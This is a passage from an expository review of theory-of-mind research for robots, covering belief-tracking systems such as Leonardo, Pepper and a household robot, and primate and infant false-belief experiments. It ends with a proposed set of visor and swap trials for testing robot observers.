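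Four tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the drop to zero is strong evidence that the vision-language model's guesses were not enough by themselves. The list is also not completely open, because the vision-language model has to propose the right task. The planner must then be able to carry it out by picking up, moving and placing things, so the system could not handle a person wiping the table.

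In a simpler two-dimensional test, the system's five best explanations included the right task about as often as people named it on their first attempt. The robot acts on its best explanation and discards the others. Zandonati and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that the robot could use its uncertainty to make learning interactive, for instance by asking the person what she meant.

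### Actors that are only roughly rational

Inverse planning uses a detour as evidence because it assumes that agents usually avoid unnecessary effort. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, counting behaviour close to the best plan for a goal as evidence of that goal. The strength of the evidence depends on β. In the worked example, increasing β from 1 to 3 brings the probability of the waypoint hypothesis after the detour to 0.99, while at β = 0 it is only 0.33. An observer that sets β too high, overestimating how carefully an agent chooses its routes, will therefore read too much into aimless wandering.

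People also depart from the shortest route in systematic ways, which a single β cannot capture. In the restaurant game, 35 players walked past the nearer restaurant. An observer that assumed players always minimised their steps would conclude that these 35 preferred the food at the other restaurant, although the game gave them no reason to prefer it.

Recent methods loosen the assumption without giving it up. *Planning as Goal Recognition* compares what the observer has seen with a range of estimated routes to the goal, so the agent need not have found the best one. Zandonati and colleagues use one rationality parameter for a person's choice of strategy and another for how efficiently she carries it out. If she chooses the right strategy but moves clumsily, their method doesn't infer that she wanted something else.

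They also assume that people prefer strategies that are hard to get wrong. In place of the cost of the best attempt, they use

F = −(1/β) log [ average of exp(−βc) ]

where the average is over many simulated attempts, c is the cost of each, and a failed attempt counts as zero. Suppose β is 1. A strategy that always works at a cost of 5 has F = 5. A strategy that works one time in ten, at a cost of 4, has F = 4 + log 10 ≈ 6.3. The model therefore expects a person to choose the reliable strategy, even though the other has the cheaper best case. Without this correction, an observer might take someone who carries a full mug the long way round a table to have some business on the far side.

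None of these changes helps if the agent is rational but misinformed. Suppose the direct route is open, but the robot in the worked example believes it is still blocked. The robot will take the detour even if its only goal is to reach the end. An observer that plans on its own map will see the detour as unnecessary and assign the waypoint a probability of 0.68. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to estimate how likely the detour is under each pair of goal and belief, such as "wants to reach the end and thinks the direct route is closed".

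## Tracking what another agent sees and believes

An observer cannot inspect another agent's map, but it can often infer what is on it. Agents learn where things are mainly by seeing them, and the observer can track who was in a position to see what.

### A record for each agent

The basic method gives the robot one record of the world for itself and another for each agent around it. It works as follows:

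1. The robot fills in each record with what it has reason to think that agent already knows.
2. When the robot detects an event, it updates its own record.
3. It works out which other agents could perceive the event, given where they were, which way they were facing and what was in the way. It updates the records of those agents only.
4. To predict what an agent will do, it plans towards that agent's goal using that agent's record.

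Suppose a mechanic puts a wrench in a red toolbox, closes the lid and goes out. While she is away, the robot sees an apprentice move the wrench to a blue toolbox.

| Event | Wrench in the robot's record | Wrench in the mechanic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic puts the wrench away | Red toolbox | Red toolbox |
| Mechanic leaves | Red toolbox | Red toolbox |
| Apprentice moves the wrench | Blue toolbox | Red toolbox |
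| Mechanic returns, both lids closed | Blue toolbox | Red toolbox |
| Mechanic opens the red toolbox | Blue toolbox | Somewhere else |

When the mechanic comes back for the wrench, the robot predicts that she will open the red toolbox, although its own record lists the wrench in the blue one. This is the standard false-belief task set in a workshop. The record the robot keeps for the mechanic is what Butterfill and Apperly call registration, and the robot treats it as a cause of her actions. Zapata and colleagues' caregiving robot kept no such lasting record, so it could not have made this prediction.

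For the last row of the table, the program has to treat an empty place as something the mechanic can see. She sees no wrench in the red toolbox, so a program that changes her record only when she sees an object would still list the wrench there and predict that she will keep looking in the same place.

### Faces, eyes and moving things

The third step of the method requires a robot to find people and work out where they are looking, and early work concentrated on this. According to Jung, roboticists generally regard a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati, who also designed Nico, as the first systematic attempt to bring psychologists' models of how theory of mind develops into robotics. An earlier version, *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, which he presented at a conference in 2000, drew on two models of child development. Alan Leslie's model separates the understanding of objects, agents'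 goals and agents' beliefs. Simon Baron-Cohen's model has four parts, which detect goals in self-propelled movement, find eyes and their direction, establish that two people are attending to the same thing, and finally represent beliefs.

Scassellati's robot, Cog, had a head, a torso, arms and two cameras in each eye. It found faces by looking for skin colour or movement and then comparing the brightness of 16 regions of a face template. For example, the left forehead should be brighter than the left temple by a certain ratio. Cog then turned its eyes to get a close-up of the person's eyes.

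Scassellati was still building the part that separates animate from inanimate things. It linked moving patches in successive images into paths, and he planned for it to treat anything that changed speed or direction without being pushed as animate. He noted that it would misclassify a tree moving in the wind.

His next step was gaze following, which he planned to develop in the same stages as infants do. At about nine months, infants follow an adult's gaze only as far as the first interesting object in the line of sight, even if the adult is looking at something beyond it. In that case, a robot at the same stage would update its record for the adult with the wrong object. Cog did not yet keep such records. It had the beginnings of the perception that belief attribution requires, but it did not attribute beliefs to anyone.

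### Leonardo's second belief system

By 2009 a robot could attribute false beliefs. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, describe Leonardo, a humanoid robot that modelled people by running its own belief system a second time on different input. If O is the set of observations from the robot's sensors, the input for the person's record is

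O′ = { P(o) : o is in O and V(o) = 1 }

where V(o) is 1 if the person could see the thing observed and 0 otherwise, and P converts the observation to the person's point of view. The program counted a thing as visible if it lay within a cone in front of the person and nothing the robot could detect was in the way. Because the person's record ran on a copy of the whole belief system, it also kept track of objects that had gone out of her sight. This is simulation theory applied to the forming of beliefs, and the filter V keeps the robot's own knowledge out of the simulation.

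Leonardo used the person's record to work out what she wanted. It matched her arm movement to one in its own repertoire, such as reaching for a lock, and looked for a task that could include that movement. If she was reaching for the lock on a box that, according to her record, held cookies, Leonardo inferred that she wanted cookies. It then checked its own record to find where the cookies really were.

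Breazeal and colleagues tested this with cookies and chips in locked boxes. An experimenter sometimes swapped the contents while an actor was out of the room. When the actor came back and tried to open a box, the helper could offer matching food from a separate supply. Twenty people and Leonardo took the test as helpers. Leonardo could open either of two small boxes by remote control.

| What the actor had seen | Right food to offer | People who offered it, out of 20 |
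|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no swap | What the box holds | 16 |
| Not the swap | What the box used to hold | 14 |
| Not the swap, and the actor is after a key in a third box | What the box that the key opens used to hold | 13 |
| Two actors: the one who missed the swap | What the box used to hold | 14 |
| Two actors: the one who saw the swap | What the box holds now | 13 |

Leonardo offered the right food in all five situations. Without the remote control, it did nothing when the actor was right, but when the actor was mistaken, it pointed to the food's real location or to the key that would give access to it.

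The situation with two actors is the most informative, because both try to open the same box with the same contents and the right responses differ. A helper that considered only the box and the actor's movement would treat them alike. The comparison with people is less informative, because some of them helped by pointing instead, and several said they had trouble remembering where the food was and who knew about it. Leonardo got its positions from ten motion-capture cameras, which followed markers on the objects and on the actors' headbands and gloves. Its designers had also given it the tasks an actor might be doing. It had to infer who believed what and which food each actor wanted. The published results list one response per situation, not a success rate.

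The same record can also change what a robot learns from a demonstration. A teacher put pegs into the holes of several blocks but not into those of a blue block, which a barrier hid from her. A simulated Leonardo concluded from its own record that the rule was to fill every block except blue ones, but from the teacher's record it concluded that the rule was to fill them all. People were less consistent. Of the 20 who watched a live teacher, six followed the rule that takes her view into account and 13 followed some other rule. Of the 21 who saw only pictures, one followed the rule that takes her view into account.

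### Beliefs about a shared plan

Leonardo's records listed objects and their properties. Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami's robot (2016) also estimated what a person believed about a joint task. *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action* (Devin, 2017) describes the system in full. The robot starts from a shared plan, a partially ordered set of actions for the person, the robot or both. It estimates what the person believes about the goal, the plan and the state of the world, and speaks up when those beliefs differ from its own in a way that matters.

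Suppose a robot and a person are making soup, and the robot salts the water while the person is answering the door. Salted water looks like plain water, so she cannot tell by looking. The robot records the salting as done but estimates that she believes it still needs doing. It can therefore tell her before she salts the soup again.

Devin tested the system in simulation and in a user study with real robots. The 2016 version considered the person's beliefs while carrying out a plan but not while making one. It could therefore correct a misunderstanding but not prevent one by choosing to add the salt while she was watching.

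### Inferring belief and desire together

Leonardo worked out the person's belief first and then used it to find her goal. Sometimes the robot is unsure about both. Bayesian theory of mind, developed by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, extends inverse planning to this case by considering every combination of belief and desire. It represents a belief as a set of probabilities over possible worlds, and it assumes that the other agent updates them by Bayes' rule:

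bₜ(y) ∝ P(oₜ | xₜ, y) × Σ P(y | y′) bₜ₋₁(y′)

Here bₜ(y) is the probability that the agent gives to world y at time t, oₜ is what the agent sees from its position xₜ, and the sum runs over the worlds y′ that might have come before. The observer then asks how well each belief b and desire d would explain the agent's actions a:

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

In the workshop, suppose the red toolbox held the wrench and the blue one a drill, and the apprentice swapped them. The robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the mechanic saw the swap through the window, and it considers her equally likely to want either tool. She walks to the red toolbox. If she always goes where she thinks her tool is, only two combinations fit:

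- She wants the wrench and missed the swap: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- She wants the drill and saw the swap: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The probability that she wants the wrench is therefore 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Now suppose she has been tightening bolts all morning, so the robot starts out 90% sure that she wants the wrench. The two products become 0.72 and 0.02. Knowing more about her goal changes the robot's estimate of what she believes, raising the probability that she missed the swap from 0.80 to 0.97.

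Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, put this model into Pepper, a humanoid robot designed to interact with people. They first tested the model on 500 simulated sequences. In each sequence, a "searcher" made eight visits, each to one of two boxes. Before a visit, a "tricker" might move a toy from one box to the other, while the searcher was either in or out of the room. A searcher who wanted the toy went to the box where it believed the toy was, and one who did not want it went to the other box.

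The share of visits at which the model inferred a false belief closely matched the share the researchers had set. When they set it to half, the model inferred a false belief about half of the time, but guessing by coin toss would give the same result, so this match doesn't show that the individual inferences were right. A match is better evidence at the extreme settings, where the searcher always or never had a false belief. The model was worse at inferring preferences when the searcher was away from the boxes. In those cases, it inferred a preference for the toy about 40% of the time or less, when the true figure was 50%.

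With Pepper, Hellou and colleagues staged one interaction of each kind, using two people and a red ball. In both, the searcher ended up beside the box where the ball had started. When he had been out of the room during the switch, Pepper inferred that he wanted the ball and directed him to the other box. When he had watched the switch, it inferred that he was not interested. Pepper drew opposite conclusions about his desire from the same final position because it attributed different beliefs to him. Pepper could easily tell the two cases apart because its face recogniser was trained on the participants, the boxes had special markers and a program counted the people in view. Two interactions show that the system can run on a robot but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

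A follow-up, *Where is My Favourite Toy?* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2024), simulated two agents, two toys and several rooms. One agent stored a skate and went outside, and the other took the skate and left a ball in its place. The first agent then returned and followed one of three scripted paths. In one, it looked for the skate, found the other agent using it and gave up. In another, it settled for the ball, and in the third, it had wanted the ball all along.

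The model's estimates mostly agreed with the beliefs that the researchers had written down as correct for each step. In one error, the model inferred early on that the first agent preferred the ball, because the agent had put the skate away. Another error occurred on the third path, when the agent found that the ball was missing from one storeroom, which left two places where it might be. The model already estimated that the agent believed the ball was in the right place, because its method also uses the agent's later actions. Using later actions helps explain an action afterwards, but a robot that has to help immediately would not have them.

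### A household robot with two maps

The strongest robot result of 2025 and 2026 dispenses with much of the special equipment. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a system that follows a person around a house and keeps two maps of the objects in it, one for the robot and one for the person. It works from the robot's location and a single camera that records colour and depth:

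1. The robot detects objects and updates their positions on its own map.
2. When it sees the person, it estimates the direction of her gaze from her hips and shoulders, since head direction is unreliable from across a room.
3. It works out a path she could have taken since it last saw her.
4. At each point on that path, it finds the objects on its own map that would have been in her field of view and not behind a wall. It copies their positions to her map.

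In the main test, a simulated person leaves a tidy house and returns to find most of the objects moved. She walks through it for about a minute with the robot behind her. Kolb and colleagues measure the robot's error as the average distance between where it estimates she believes each object is and where she actually believes it is. If the estimate is right for two objects and 3 metres out for a third, the error is 1 metre. In a house where nothing had moved, the error stayed below 0.25 metres with the robot's own perception and below 0.15 metres with perfect perception, which suggests that much of the error came from the simulator.

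The system can then list the objects that the person is wrong about and ask a language model which of them matter for her task, such as cooking or laundry. *MindHelper* (2026) gives a simulated robot a stricter task, in which it should mention a false belief only if the belief is keeping the person from making progress.

Kolb and colleagues ran the same core code on a Stretch, a mobile robot with an arm, where it could identify a person and estimate her beliefs despite what they call "substantial hardware limitations". But their measurements come from the simulation, and the system still needs an initial map of the house and a notification whenever someone adds or removes an object. The simulated person is also simpler than a real one, who might walk past a cup without noticing it. The simulated person's beliefs follow from what the simulator puts in front of her, so the test measures how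 well the robot reconstructs what she could see.

### What one agent thinks another thinks

Suppose the mechanic was in the corridor when the apprentice moved the wrench, and saw him do it through the open door while his back was to her. She knows that the wrench is in the blue toolbox, but he thinks she believes it is in the red one. When she comes in, he will probably tell her that he has moved it. A robot that saw all this could not predict his remark from its records of where each of them believes the wrench is, because both records have it in the blue toolbox. It needs another record, of what the apprentice thinks the mechanic believes. An event belongs in that record only if he perceived it and perceived that she could too. Children usually begin to pass tests of this kind at six or seven, a few years after they pass the ordinary false-belief task.

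The number of records grows quickly with depth. If m other agents are present and the robot tracks beliefs to depth d, it needs

1 + m + m² + … + mᵈ

records, because each agent at each level may have beliefs about m others, including the robot. With one other agent this is only d + 1. With four co-workers and a depth of three it is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85.

Uncertainty makes the growth steep even with one other agent. If the robot considers ten versions of what the mechanic may believe, and for each, ten versions of what she may think the robot believes, it has 100 combinations at depth two and 1,000 at depth three. It also has to make a plan for each combination to predict actions. The corridor robots would have faced the same problem if each had simulated the other's engine. A designer can limit the computation by tracking nested beliefs only about the few objects relevant to the task, or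 by stopping at a fixed depth.

### Where the records go wrong

Every entry in a robot's record of another agent depends on a judgement about what that agent could see. Kolb and colleagues' robot assumes that people look where their torso faces, so it will be wrong about a person who glances over her shoulder. It also assumes that only walls block a view, which Kolb and colleagues justify by saying that objects rarely did so in their tests. In a workshop full of open cabinet doors, objects would often block the view. If the robot overestimates what the mechanic has seen, it will keep quiet while she searches in the wrong place, and if it underestimates this, it will tell her things she already knows.

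Events that the robot misses cause a deeper problem. Leonardo and Kolb's robot both build the person's record by filtering the robot's own observations, so her record can never be more up to date than the robot's. If the mechanic moves the wrench while the robot is charging next door, the robot will attribute its own false belief to her. Her behaviour may then reveal the mistake. If she walks straight to the blue toolbox for the wrench, either she is confused or she knows something that the robot does not. In Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton's *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, when a teammate does something unexpected, the robot simulates several models of that person, including models with other knowledge and beliefs, and looks for the most likely cause.

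People also form beliefs about things they have not seen. The mechanic may know that the apprentice always puts wrenches away in the blue toolbox, or he may have phoned to tell her. A record based only on what she sees will miss both. People also forget, as Leonardo's human counterparts did within a few minutes. Leonardo's belief system deletes stale entries, but the robot tracks the person's beliefs with a copy of that system, so her entries expire on the robot's schedule rather than hers. In their 2024 model, Hellou and colleagues allow for unseen changes by giving them eight times the usual weight when the agent updates its beliefs, a figure they chose after trying various settings. How readily real people expect their things to have moved would have to be measured, and it probably differs between a workshop and a museum.

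### Whether a belief record models a mind

Designers programmed the link between seeing and believing into all of these robots. A sceptic could say that such a robot is just following an elaborate version of the behaviour rule "people look for things where they last saw them". The rule and the record give the same prediction for the mechanic's search.

The record has more uses than the rule. The rule leads straight from circumstances to a search, while the record is a separate entry that the robot can combine with any goal, so it can help the robot predict where the mechanic will look, what help she needs and which lie would fool her. Leonardo used one kind of record both to find out what people wanted and to work out what a teacher meant. Records used in this way meet Penn and Povinelli's definition, which applies whether the robot learned to keep them or had them built in.

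So a designer-written record can count as modelling a mind, though a very limited one. Most of these records contain little more than objects and places, with no entry for the mechanic's reasons and no way to represent a visitor who mistakes one two-coloured robot for two. It also matters what the robot does with the record. Leonardo treated a person's belief as a cause of her actions. Kolb and colleagues' robot attributes false beliefs to a person by comparing her map with its own, and it tells her about the differences, but it does not yet use those beliefs to explain or predict what she does.

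## Tests that separate positions, intentions and beliefs

A robot that keeps a record of the mechanic's beliefs and a robot that follows the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" both predict that she will open the red toolbox. An engineer who wrote the two programs knows which robot represents her beliefs. Researchers have no such program to read for a chimpanzee or an infant, and a trained neural network is nearly as hard to interpret, so they have to find out by experiment whether such an observer represents anyone's mind. Psychologists have argued for decades about which experiments could show this. Roboticists can adapt most of the psychologists' designs, and can also manipulate a robot in ways that are impossible with an animal.

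### The behaviour-rule objection

In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) illustrates the problem with two chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al notices that it is daylight, that Bert's eyes are open and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he infers from these conditions that Bert sees the predator, and takes this to explain why Bert runs away. But Al may only have learned that chimpanzees run in such conditions, and he would expect Bert to run in either case.

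Heyes reviewed studies of six kinds of primate behaviour, from imitation to deception, and concluded that chance or some process without concepts of mental states could have produced every result. An animal using such a process could still reason with abstract categories, but it would apply them only to things it can observe, such as posture and direction of gaze.

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) turned this criticism of particular studies into a general argument. Nobody can observe seeing directly, so an observer has to infer it from a cue, such as which way the other animal is facing. Any observer that attributes seeing must therefore detect the cue, and it could succeed by responding to the cue alone, so its success does not show that it attributed anything.

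Povinelli and Vonk apply the argument to the experiments in which subordinate chimpanzees competed with a dominant rival for hidden food. In one control condition, someone moved the food after both animals had watched it being placed, and the subordinates held back more often if the rival had watched the move too. In another, a new dominant replaced the one that had watched the food being placed. A subordinate could follow one rule in both cases: avoid the food if the current rival was present and facing it when it was put where it is now. They expected further controls to have the same problem: "Control will chase control with no end in sight." Penn and Povinelli later raised the same objection to research on animal theory of mind as a whole.

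The argument is valid, but it applies very widely. In a commentary printed with Heyes's article, the behaviourist William Baum pointed out that children also have only observable cues to learn from. He suggested that even adults may simply have learned to talk about what others see and know when certain cues are present. Few people would accept that conclusion. The objection can distinguish chimpanzees or robots from people only if some evidence could count against a behaviour rule.

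### The argument from economy

One reply is that a single inner state can replace many rules. Suppose a chimpanzee attends to five cues: whether a rival's eyes are open, where its head points, where its body points, whether anything blocks its view, and how bright the light is. The chimpanzee uses these cues to adjust four behaviours: taking food, hiding food, begging and following the rival's gaze. Separate rules would need up to 5 × 4 = 20 links between cues and behaviours. If all five cues feed one state, "the rival sees the food", and that state controls all four behaviours, 5 + 4 = 9 links are enough. The psychologist Andrew Whiten called such a state an intervening variable, and *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes his proposal as the closest thing to a criterion both sides could accept.

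Povinelli and Vonk answer that everyone already agrees that chimpanzees have intervening variables. The saving comes from having one variable in the middle, whatever it represents, so a chimpanzee with the category "oriented towards the food" would also need only nine links. A chimpanzee that attributes seeing needs this category too, to infer the seeing, so the account in which chimpanzees attribute seeing is longer. They allow that someone could invent data that only a mental state would simplify, but deny that the evidence on chimpanzees is like that.

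Heyes adds that simplicity would not show that an explanation is correct, because evolution need not have produced the simplest mechanism. Explanations that refer to minds may be easier for us to follow, but that isn't evidence for them either, since ease depends on what a reader has studied.

The sceptics are right that counting links can't show what the middle variable represents. But their category, "oriented towards the food", can predict behaviour in the dark, behind glass, behind a screen and with closed eyes only if it covers everything that affects whether the rival can see. A useful test therefore needs a case in which what the other agent can see differs from what its orientation and surroundings suggest.

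The economy argument also leads to a prediction that roboticists can test. Suppose a robot learns, while deciding when to pass a vehicle, that a driver behind a fogged windscreen misses things. If one variable controls all its responses to drivers, the robot should immediately begin to warn such drivers and stop following their gaze. A robot with separate rules would have to learn each response separately. Passing this test would show only that the responses share a variable.

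Call and Tomasello (2008) argue that chimpanzees do well on many different tasks involving goals and perception, and that one ability would explain all these results. Heyes had already objected to this reasoning. She imagines three animals that each snatch food from a companion, the first when the companion is lying on its back, the second when the companion is sexually excited and the third when the companion is chasing something. An onlooker may see deception in all three, although each animal may have learned only to respond to its own cue. A collection of results supports theory of mind only if theory of mind explains the individual results better than rival explanations do.

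### Swapping two objects

An observer that attributes a goal to an agent should expect the agent to keep pursuing the same object after the object has moved. The psychologist Amanda Woodward tested this with infants in 1998. An actor's arm repeatedly reached for one of two side-by-side toys until the infants lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. In some test events the arm took a new path to the same toy, and in others it took the old path to the other toy.

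Infants look longer at things they do not expect. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the arm grasped the new toy, although it had moved exactly as before. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker effect. The nine-month-olds did not show this effect when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, so they had not just linked one toy with whatever moved towards it.

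*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) turns this experiment into a test for machines. A program watches eight animations in which an agent moves to the same object in roughly the same place. The object then changes places with another, and the agent goes either to its usual object or to the other one, which is now in the usual place. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) explains that a program passes if it rates going to the usual object as more plausible. Other parts of the benchmark test whether the program expects agents to move efficiently, to have different preferences, to choose a goal they can reach over one they can't, and to take preparatory steps such as removing an obstacle.

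*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that infants expected agents to go for objects, whereas AI models often predicted that agents would move to the object's old location. A network can easily make this mistake if the object always appeared in the same location in its training examples.

The swap rules out the possibility that the observer has learned a place or a path. The observer could still be using a rule such as "this arm goes to the bear", which doesn't involve desire. If a goal is only the outcome at which movements are directed, as in Butterfill and Apperly's thin sense, such a rule may be most of what goal attribution requires. The swap also doesn't test whether the observer attributes beliefs, because the agent can see where both objects are.

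### Unwilling or unable

A person who holds out food and then does not hand it over may be teasing or clumsy. Researchers use this ambiguity to vary the intention while keeping the outcome the same. In one test, a person offers a chimpanzee food through a hole in a transparent panel. In some trials the person pulls the food back each time the chimpanzee reaches for it, and in others the person keeps fumbling and dropping it. Chimpanzees tend to gesture more and leave sooner when the person is teasing, and infants from about nine months show more impatience with a teasing adult than with a clumsy one.

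*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* recounts an earlier experiment, from the 1990s, that found no such sensitivity. Chimpanzees showed no preference between a person who had spilled their juice by accident and one who had done it on purpose. Povinelli and Vonk would not accept even a positive result as evidence that chimpanzees understand intentions, because they count the difference between spilling and pouring among the cues an animal can simply observe. Pulling food back also looks different from dropping it.

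An experimenter can remove that difference by using a robot arm, which can repeat a movement almost exactly. Suppose an arm carries a cube towards a tray, stops 10 cm short, waits and withdraws. In some trials the arm is at the limit of its reach. In others it has 30 cm to spare, but its program makes it withhold the cube. The experimenter then moves the tray 10 cm closer. An observer that attributes intentions to the arm will predict that it now delivers the cube in the first case and stops short again in the second. An observer that models only the movement will make the same prediction in both cases.

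A behaviour rule could still cover this one case, for example "an arm at full stretch lets go when the tray comes closer". The experimenter can make such rules less plausible by changing the obstacle to delivery, for example to a tight cable or a weight limit. An observer that attributes the intention should handle each new obstacle without further training.

### Barriers known only from experience

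Heyes proposed a test in which outward appearance gives no clue to what an agent can see. The observer has to rely on its own experience of seeing or not seeing, so psychologists call this an experience-projection test. Her version for chimpanzees has three stages:

1. The chimpanzee puts on two pairs of goggles that differ outwardly only in the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. It never sees anyone else wear either.
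2. It learns to find hidden food by following the advice of a trainer who was in the room when the food was hidden, and ignoring a trainer who had left.
3. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay in the room but wear goggles, one pair of each kind. The experimenter rewards every choice in these trials or none, so that the chimpanzee cannot learn the answer from the rewards.

If the chimpanzee prefers the trainer in the see-through goggles, it can't have learned this by watching people in goggles. The see-through goggles would have red rims for half of the animals and blue rims for the other half, so that a preference for one colour couldn't explain the result. Povinelli and Vonk, the leading sceptics, endorsed a similar test with a red and a blue bucket, so they had said in advance what evidence would change their minds.

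Researchers later combined this idea with the false-belief task. Senju and colleagues (2011) gave 36 infants, aged about 18 months, several minutes' experience with a blindfold. Half got an opaque blindfold, and the rest got one that looked the same but that they could see through. All the infants then watched the same video. In it, a puppet put a toy in the left-hand of two boxes while an actor watched. The actor then put on a blindfold, the puppet took the toy away, and the actor uncovered her eyes. An eye tracker recorded where the infants looked just before she would have reached for a box.

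Of the 18 infants who believed the blindfold was opaque, 14 looked first to the left, where the actor would wrongly expect the toy to be. Only 6 of the other 18 did. Both groups had watched the same actor make the same movements, so a rule based only on those movements could not explain the difference.

*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reports a version run with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. An experimenter showed each ape objects beside and behind a cloth barrier. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes. For the other 24 it was a mesh that looked the same from a distance but could be seen through up close. The apes then watched a video in which a person saw a character in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier. The character moved the object to the other box, then left with it.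 The person came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds, without favouring either.

Kano and colleagues scored each ape's looking as

D = (t₁ − t₂) / (t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ is the time spent looking at the box where the person last saw the object and t₂ the time spent on the other box. An ape that looks at them for two seconds and one second scores 0.33. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque scored above zero on average, and higher than the other group, whose scores did not differ reliably from zero.

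This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, which left 13 scores in one group and 17 in the other. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.033, so a difference that large would be fairly unusual by chance but not extraordinary. The direction of the first look did not differ between the groups of apes, although it had differed between the groups of infants.

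Other results are also mixed. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which chimpanzees ignored what they had learned about face masks when following a person's gaze, but used what they had learned about box lids when stealing food. Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 dogs with two tunnels, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the transparent tunnel when they wanted to see the experimenter, so most remembered which was which. Yet they followed her gaze no more often when she looked into the transparent tunnel than when she looked into the opaque one. In a second task, the dogs did not prefer to steal food where the opaque screen blocked her view.

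Doubts have also grown about looking as a measure. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the procedure on which Senju and colleagues had built does not reliably make two-year-olds predict an action. In a large multi-laboratory project, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), the looks of 703 adults differed according to whether an agent knew something, but those of 521 toddlers did not. The blindfold experiment therefore needs a replication of its own, though these results do not refute it. A robot can be tested without measuring looks, because it can output its prediction as a path or a location.

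Even a clear success would leave room for a more elaborate behaviour rule. Kano and colleagues themselves propose that agents search where they last had a line of sight that was not blocked by a learned property of a barrier. On this view, the ape adds a learned fact about the cloth to what it already knows about barriers. Lonardo and colleagues reply that a barrier is transparent only to a visual system, and only from certain positions, so the ape has at least learned something about seeing. This is a good argument for perspective-taking, since an observer capable of it can learn from its own view what a barrier does to somebody else's view, but it is less clear whether the ape also attributes a belief.

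### Four observers and four trials

These designs can be combined into one set of trials for a robot. The actor is a wheeled robot that wants a red cube and remembers where it last saw it. There are three stations, A, B and C. In eight practice runs the red cube is at A and a blue cube is at B, and the actor drives straight to A. Four observers watch these runs:

- The motion observer extrapolates from the actor's past movements, and expects it to take the same path again.
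- The rule observer expects the actor to drive straight to the place where the red cube last lay in its line of sight. It counts anything that looks solid as blocking the line.
- The goal observer knows that the actor wants the red cube, and plans a route to it on the observer's own map.
- The belief observer knows the same goal but plans on a separate record of what the actor has seen. It uses its own experience to judge what the actor can see through.

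The trials are as follows:

1. **Swapped objects.** The red and blue cubes change places while the actor watches.
2. **Blocked route.** The red cube is at A, but a sheet of glass stands across the direct path. Tape along its edges makes it easy to detect.
3. **Object moved unseen.** The actor watches the experimenter take away the blue cube and move the red one from A to B. A screen then comes down in front of the actor, and the experimenter moves the red cube to C. Lids cover all three stations before the screen goes up.
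4. **Visor.** This trial is the same as the last, except that the actor wears a visor over its camera instead of having a screen in front of it. There are two visors, a green one and a yellow one, and both look opaque from outside. The observer has worn both and could see through the green one. It has never watched another robot wear either.

| Trial | Motion observer | Rule observer | Goal observer | Belief observer |
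|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped objects | A | B | B | B |
| Blocked route | Into the glass | Into the glass | Round the glass to A | Round the glass to A |
| Object moved unseen | A | B | C | B |
| Visor, opaque | A | B | C | B |
| Visor, see-through | A | B | C | C |

The belief observer is right every time. Swapping the objects separates the motion observer from the other three. Blocking the route separates the rule observer from the goal and belief observers, and moving the object unseen separates the goal observer from the belief observer. Together these three tests separate all six pairs, but they separate the rule observer from the belief observer only by the detour, and a designer could easily remove that difference by adding "and goes round obstacles" to the rule. Only the see-through visor would then separate the two.

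The experimenter has to test with both visors. The rule observer predicts correctly with the opaque visor and the goal observer with the see-through one, so a test with only one visor would let one of them pass. Only the belief observer changes its prediction when the visor changes.

The cube's first move, from A to B, is also necessary. Without it, the actor would have last seen the cube at A, and the motion observer would pass the false-belief trial by predicting the usual path. The glass blocks the actor's path but not its view, unlike the box in the hidden-food experiment by Chen and colleagues.

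A robot can keep belief records and still fail the visor trial. Leonardo treated anything it could detect in front of a person as blocking her view, so it would probably predict B with both visors. Kolb and colleagues' household robot assumes that only walls block a view, so it would predict C with both. Each robot keeps a separate record for the other agent but uses a fixed rule to decide what goes into that record. Failing the visor trial therefore doesn't show that an observer lacks a belief record, just as the dogs' failure doesn't show that they have no idea what people see.

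To pass, a robot would need to store what each visor did to its own camera and use it when updating the actor's record. An engineer could easily program this, so it would be more interesting if a trained observer did it without being designed to. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) goes some way towards this with a network that learns to estimate beliefs and intentions from its own behaviour, and then observes others.

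 Estimating beliefs helped it most when the target was hidden, although accuracy in that setting ranged only from 37.44% to 63.11%.

A network trained on thousands of visor trials could learn the right answers by colour, so the experimenter should keep all four trials out of the training data and vary the stations, colours and starting points. The experimenter should also repeat the trials, because an observer that picked one of the three stations at random would get all four trials that end in a choice of station right about once in 81 attempts. Reporting each trial separately is better than adding up the scores. Krupenye and Call (2019) argue that theory of mind is probably a set of interacting mechanisms, and a total score would hide which of them a robot lacks.

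### Looking inside the observer

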